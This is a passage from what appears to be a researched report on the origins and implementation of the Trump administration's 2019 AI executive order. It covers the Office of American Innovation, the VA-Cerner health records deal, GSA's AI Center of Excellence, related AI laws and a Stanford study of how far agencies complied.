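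John Curran of MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, reported that Kratsios, speaking elsewhere the same day, called the meeting a "great listening session" and the start of a longer conversation. White House officials said it would be one of a series of private sessions, and that ideas from them would later reach the president. According to the Examiner's anonymous source, Trump arrived near the end and talked mainly about trade. He therefore probably learned little about AI there.

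The invitation shows that Kushner and Liddell were willing to put their names to a meeting on AI. It is weaker evidence about OAI, because only two of the four people on it had worked in the office's leadership, and Liddell was by then deputy chief of staff for the whole White House. Reporters could not attend the meeting, and no published account describes anything Kushner said. The Select Committee had already been at work for six months, so the December guests are more likely to have affected the order's emphasis, or its support inside the White House, than its main contents.

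### Who drafted the AI order

The only direct report on the drafting is Cornillie's remark that OSTP drafted the order "in large part". He did not say how he knew, and his wording allows for other contributors. OMB and the National Security Council, which both had tasks under the order, and Liddell, through the policy process he ran, would be obvious candidates.

Other evidence supports Cornillie. MuckRock reported in *The Trump administration orders government to speed up its use of AI* that the order's principles echoed many of the conclusions of OSTP's May 2018 summit. Kratsios also presented the order to the public. On the day Trump signed it, the White House (2019) promoted a Wired op-ed on why the country needed an AI strategy, and Brookings identified Kratsios as its author. OSTP had also organized the summit and co-chaired the committee, which matters because an official can promote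 a policy that others wrote.

No account credits Kushner, Liddell or OAI's staff for the order, which is weak evidence against their having had a large role in it. Press coverage mostly dealt with the order's contents and lack of funding, and White House staff often help with an order without anyone reporting it.

Liddell did take an interest in the subject. In April 2019 he told a Milken Institute conference that government should work with companies on AI and other new technologies, and that releasing federal data was "critical to encouraging innovation", according to NZEDGE's *Liddell Says U.S. Government Digital Assets Vital for Unleashing Innovation*. He gave the example of GPS, which the government had opened to the public. Better access to federal data was one of the order's objectives, but it was already official policy by April, and Liddell, as a deputy chief of staff, would be expected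 to support it.

### What the participants said later

Kratsios has returned to the subject most often. He became director of OSTP in Trump's second term, and in July 2025 he discussed the origins of the administration's new AI plan at CSIS, a Washington think tank. In the transcript, *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), he gives Trump "a lot of credit" for signing the country's first executive order on AI in February 2019. He also describes the main purpose of the 2019 strategy as leadership in research and development, which was OSTP's field rather than OAI's.

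Six weeks later, in *AI've Got a Plan*, his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Kratsios (2025) dated the American AI Initiative to 2018. This was probably a slip, since the order is from 2019, but he may have been thinking of the summit and the Select Committee. The testimony again credits Trump and does not mention Kushner. Kratsios was defending the president's current policy as a member of his administration, so he had more reason to credit Trump than former colleagues.

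Kushner published a memoir, *Breaking History*, in August 2022. Axios' *Kushner's memoir* (2022) describes it as an account of his four years in the White House that culminates in the Abraham Accords, the 2020 agreements between Israel and several Arab states. A review in The Conversation found it self-serving but full of interesting detail. Any claim of credit in it would need support from another source. The omission of a subject would prove little, since Kushner had a diplomatic success to write about that was far better known than any technology policy.

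Liddell had the clearest reason to mention AI. In February 2026 he joined the board of the AI company Anthropic. Its announcement cites his time as deputy chief of staff and as director of the American Technology Council, "focused on modernizing government technology". Neither the announcement nor his Council on Foreign Relations biography, which lists the same White House posts, mentions the AI order or any other AI policy. If Liddell had played a large part in the country's first executive order on AI, Anthropic would probably have wanted to say so, though short biographies leave out a great deal.

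## What came of the modernization work and the AI order

Kushner's office left behind a plan for federal computer systems, a share in a new modernization fund, a veterans' health-records project and the Centers of Excellence. The Centers later took on AI, which is the most concrete link between the office and AI policy. The 2019 AI order produced several documents, most of them late. They came mainly from OMB, the Department of Commerce and the Select Committee.

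### The IT Modernization Report and the new fund

In May 2017 a presidential order on cybersecurity required the Department of Homeland Security, OMB and GSA to produce a report on modernizing federal technology. Liddell coordinated the agencies as director of the American Technology Council. According to Nextgov's *Save the dates* (2017), he led the effort with Jack Wilmer, a senior policy adviser at OSTP. The draft came out in late summer and the final report on 13 December 2017.

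The report covered moving agencies' systems to the cloud, sharing services between agencies, buying network services and protecting the most sensitive systems. It also covered the rules that route agencies' internet traffic through a few monitored gateways. These rules made cloud services awkward to use, and OMB issued new rules on internet connections in September 2019. Microsoft's training page *Describe the Federal Government IT Modernization Report of 2017* adds that agencies were to re-examine their contracts and consider ending funding for old systems to pay for new ones. The plan had dozens of deliverables, with deadlines counted from 1 January 2018. Nextgov did not list AI among the main topics.

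Kushner's June 2017 summit had a small effect on the *Final IT Modernization Report*. Liddell and Wilmer wrote in it that the chief executives' ideas about cybersecurity had helped persuade them to publish the draft for comment. More than 100 companies and individuals replied within three weeks, and the two men revised the text throughout.

Trump signed the Modernizing Government Technology Act the day before the report came out, as part of the annual defense bill. The act created a modernization fund that agencies could borrow from, and Congress put in $100 million for the first year. Obama had asked for a $3.1 billion fund of this kind in 2016, and the House had passed an earlier version of the bill that September. Kushner had claimed some of the credit for OAI, which helped the stalled proposal become law.

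### The veterans' health records

On 5 June 2017 David Shulkin, the secretary of veterans affairs, announced that his department would replace its own health-records software with a system from Cerner, a Kansas City company. The Pentagon had already chosen Cerner in 2015, under Obama, in a contract worth $4.3 billion. Shulkin used a "public interest" exception to avoid competitive bidding, according to KCUR's *VA Awards Big Electronic Health Records Contract To Cerner* (2017). He said the two departments needed the same system because service members' records have to follow them when they leave the military.

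In a leaked talk to congressional interns, Kushner described his part in the Cerner deal. In the account quoted in Siwicki's *How Jared Kushner helped the VA pick Cerner... quickly*, he and Shulkin called the defense secretary, James Mattis, who sent over his top five people on medical records. The group met the veterans department's contract staff and "came back in two weeks with something that made a lot of sense." Kushner said the department had been discussing the problem for 16 years without result. Becker's Hospital Review's *In leaked audio, Jared Kushner says VA-Cerner decision happened in '2 weeks'* quotes him calling the deal "one of the great successes we've had so far."

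Kushner was praising his own work, but the dates partly support him. Shulkin had said in March that he would decide in July, so the decision came about a month early. The Pentagon's earlier choice had also made Cerner the obvious candidate, and the department had its own reasons to switch. It wanted to spend less on developing software and more on its core work, according to the House Veterans' Affairs Committee's *The Veterans' Electronic Health Record Modernization Oversight Act of 2017*.

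The rest of the project moved much more slowly. Trump fired Shulkin in March 2018, before the contract was signed. Shulkin said he was fired because he opposed privatizing veterans' care, which the White House denied (KCUR, 2018). Acting Secretary Robert Wilkie signed the contract on 17 May 2018, almost a year after the announcement. It had a ceiling of $10 billion over ten years (Wilkie, 2018, *Statement by Acting Secretary Robert Wilkie*). *Ranking Member Walz Statement On VA EHR Contract*, from the House Veterans' Affairs Committee Democrats, put the whole overhaul at $16 billion, presumably because it involved more than the payments to Cerner.

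The first hospital, in Spokane, Washington, began using the system in October 2020. In April 2023 the department halted most further installations to fix problems at the first five sites. Kushner had secured a quick decision by bringing senior people together and setting a short deadline, but that method could do little to help with the years of installation that followed, and OAI had closed long before the halt.

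### From the Centers of Excellence to an AI center

The Centers of Excellence began at the Department of Agriculture. GSA's specialists worked with the department on cloud computing, call centers, customer service, data analysis and the consolidation of computing facilities. The teams belonged to GSA's Technology Transformation Services, which the Obama administration had set up in 2016, so OAI had added a new program to a digital service it inherited. By October 2019 GSA also had agreements with the Department of Housing and Urban Development, the Office of Personnel Management and the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

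AI entered the program in the autumn of 2019, after three other groups had taken up the same idea. On 8 May 2019, five senators introduced a bill to create an AI center at GSA (U.S. Senate, *AI in Government Act of 2019*, 2019). One was Gary Peters, who had questioned the ethics of Kushner's office a year earlier. OSTP held a White House summit on AI in government on 9 September. The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center also wanted technical help. Federal News Network's *GSA, DoD turn to each other for help to improve AI capabilities* (2019) called the Pentagon center's agreement with GSA "a partnership of convenience", since GSA wanted to start an AI center of its own.

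More than 175 people from government, industry and universities attended the September summit. Speakers included Droegemeier, Kent and Ivanka Trump, according to FEDmanager's *White House Holds AI Summit*. Lynne Parker, OSTP's assistant director for AI, led a panel on how agencies were already using the technology. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence for the American People* covers best practices, partnerships and the federal AI workforce in its description of the summit, but no new program.

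OSTP convened the summit, according to ASME's *White House Hosts Summit to Explore Use of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, and also wrote the official summary. Its role matters more here than what the speakers said, because two years earlier Kushner's office would have been the natural host for a meeting on the government's own technology.

GSA announced its agreement with the Pentagon's center on 25 September. In its press release (GSA, 2019), Anil Cheriyan, who ran Technology Transformation Services, said the agency was building an AI Center of Excellence. On 8 October he said AI would become the program's sixth area of work. The first projects with the Pentagon were to cover disaster response, humanitarian aid and predicting when equipment would need maintenance.

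At the October event, Liddell said AI would "likely transform our world over the next five to 10 years" and that he wanted the new center to push good practice "through every agency", according to Federal Times (2019). This is the clearest case of someone from Kushner's original team promoting a particular AI program, but Federal Times identified Liddell as deputy chief of staff and did not mention Kushner or OAI. The AI center grew out of a program that OAI had started, but it is less clear that anyone at OAI took part in the decision to add AI.

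There is little independent evidence of what the new center achieved early on. At the October event, GSA's administrator, Emily Murphy, said the agency's 28 software bots had saved 50,000 hours of work and found 400,000 mislabeled products in a purchasing catalog. The AI center did not produce these results, because the bots were already running, and many such programs follow fixed rules without learning anything. A year later, GSA (2020) announced five achievements that it said had sped up the Pentagon center's "operational maturity", but the two partners were describing their own project, and the phrase is hard to check.

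### What Congress did with the centers

Congress passed two laws on the centers in 2020. The first, the Information Technology Modernization Centers of Excellence Program Act, gave the whole program a statutory basis. There were ten centers at the time, according to a government handbook entry on the act. The act required GSA to report to Congress every year on its agreements with other agencies, including their schedules, deliverables and total value. It was set to expire seven years after enactment, in 2027.

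The second law was the AI in Government Act, which Trump signed on 27 December 2020 as part of a large spending bill. It created the AI Center of Excellence by statute, more than a year after GSA began building one. The center was to bring experts together, publish information about agencies' AI projects, and advise agencies, OMB and OSTP. GSA had to staff it as far as possible with its own employees and people borrowed from other agencies.

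Under section 103(d) of the U.S. Congress' *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020), the center's mandate would end after five years, on 27 December 2025, unless Congress extended it. The limit was already in the text the House considered in September 2020, according to the Congressional Record (2020). Other parts of the act were meant to last longer. OMB had to issue guidance on how agencies buy and use AI and update it every two years for ten years. The Office of Personnel Management had to define a job category for AI specialists.

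OAI has no role in the act, although the office still existed when Trump signed it. Congress gave the duties to GSA, OMB, OSTP and the Office of Personnel Management, which was sensible because the work was meant to continue after a president's advisers left.

### How much of the AI order agencies carried out

The most thorough check of agencies' compliance is *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), by Lawrence, Cui and Ho of Stanford. They divided the February 2019 order, a December 2020 order on agencies' own use of AI, and the AI in Government Act into 45 instructions, such as "shall publish" or "shall consider". In October and November 2022 they searched public records for evidence that agencies had followed each instruction. They counted late work as done, and gave agencies credit for open-ended duties if the public evidence was strong.

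| Text | Instructions | Done | Unknown | Not done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 order | 23 | 9 | 13 | 1 |
| December 2020 order | 16 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| AI in Government Act | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 45 | 12 | 26 | 7 |

The study's text puts the number of completed instructions at 11, but its detailed tables add up to 12. Either number is about a quarter of the total. The February 2019 order had the highest share completed, at 39%.

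Researchers could confirm that officials had completed five of that order's nine tasks with deadlines. The National Institute of Standards and Technology published its standards plan in August 2019, the month it was due. OMB asked the public about federal data about two months late and, according to the study, also looked into barriers to using the data. The Select Committee's report on cloud computing was due in August 2019 and appeared in November 2020. The researchers could not determine whether officials had finished the other four tasks, which concerned data inventories, better data for researchers, AI education and the plan to protect the American lead.

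OMB's memorandum on regulation was the most important of the late documents. OMB published a draft in January 2020 and the final version on 17 November 2020, 15 months after the deadline and two weeks after Trump lost the election. It set out ten principles, including public participation, fairness and weighing costs against benefits, and suggested alternatives to regulation such as pilot programs and voluntary standards. This was close to the light approach Kratsios had announced in May 2018. The memorandum did not apply to the government's own use of AI, the subject nearest to OAI's work.

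Agencies with regulatory powers then had until 17 May 2021 to publish plans for following the memorandum. By November 2022 only five of the 41 agencies examined had done so: the Departments of Energy, Health and Human Services, and Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Agency for International Development. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section of its plan, while Health and Human Services listed 11 laws that let it regulate AI, ten barriers to using the technology and four planned regulatory actions. The Department of Transportation, which oversees aircraft and car safety, did not publish a plan.

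The figure of 41 is an estimate, because the Select Committee never published a list of the agencies that had to reply. The researchers asked one of its members for the list and got no answer. The deadline fell four months into Joe Biden's presidency, so his administration shares the blame for the missing plans.

The order's rule on spending reports had a clearer result. The first figures, from September 2019, showed about $973 million requested for non-defense AI research in fiscal 2020. The White House called the new reports a baseline. Later budgets could be compared with them, but one year's total could not show whether the order had increased spending.

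The 13 instructions marked unknown include the clauses on advice to the American Technology Council and the workers' council. The Select Committee may have given advice in meetings that left no public record.

An agency may have followed an instruction marked "unknown" in the table, because the researchers could see only public documents. They also weighted minor and major duties equally. They had few comparable studies of orders on other subjects, so the results may reflect how agencies treat presidential orders in general. They mainly blamed a shortage of expertise and leadership, made worse by vague instructions. They acknowledged that agencies may also put less effort into orders from an outgoing president, which fits the December 2020 order better than the February 2019 one.

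That later order required most civilian agencies to publish lists of how they used AI. Of 49 agencies and sub-agencies already known to use machine learning, 23 had published no list. Customs and Border Protection left out its facial recognition system for travelers, even though the agency had a public website about the system. Public attention seems to have helped. After the study first came out, as Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), at least eight more agencies posted a list or an explanation, including GSA, the home of the AI center.

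### What lasted after January 2021

After OAI and the American Technology Council ended, the programs they had promoted continued at GSA and OMB, where career staff were already running them.

Much of the arrangement for coordinating federal AI work that Trump had made by executive order in 2019 became law shortly before he left office. On 1 January 2021, Congress overrode his veto of a defense bill that included the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. The act created a National AI Initiative Office within OSTP to coordinate this work, and OSTP opened it on 12 January. The act also set up an outside advisory committee to track progress.

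Work under the AI in Government Act started more slowly. By late 2022 OMB and the personnel office had missed all of the act's four deadlines. OMB issued the guidance on agencies' use of AI in March 2024, about two and a half years late, and the second Trump administration replaced it in April 2025. In January 2025 Stanford HAI found that agencies had carried out newer requirements, such as appointing chief AI officers, much better than the earlier ones.

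In 2026 the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act is still in force and runs until January 2031. The law on the Centers of Excellence expires in about a year. OMB must still keep its AI guidance up to date, but the AI center's five-year mandate has run out unless Congress renewed it. Biden did not revoke the February 2019 order, and neither did Trump's AI order of January 2025, so it appears to remain in effect, though all its original deadlines are long past.
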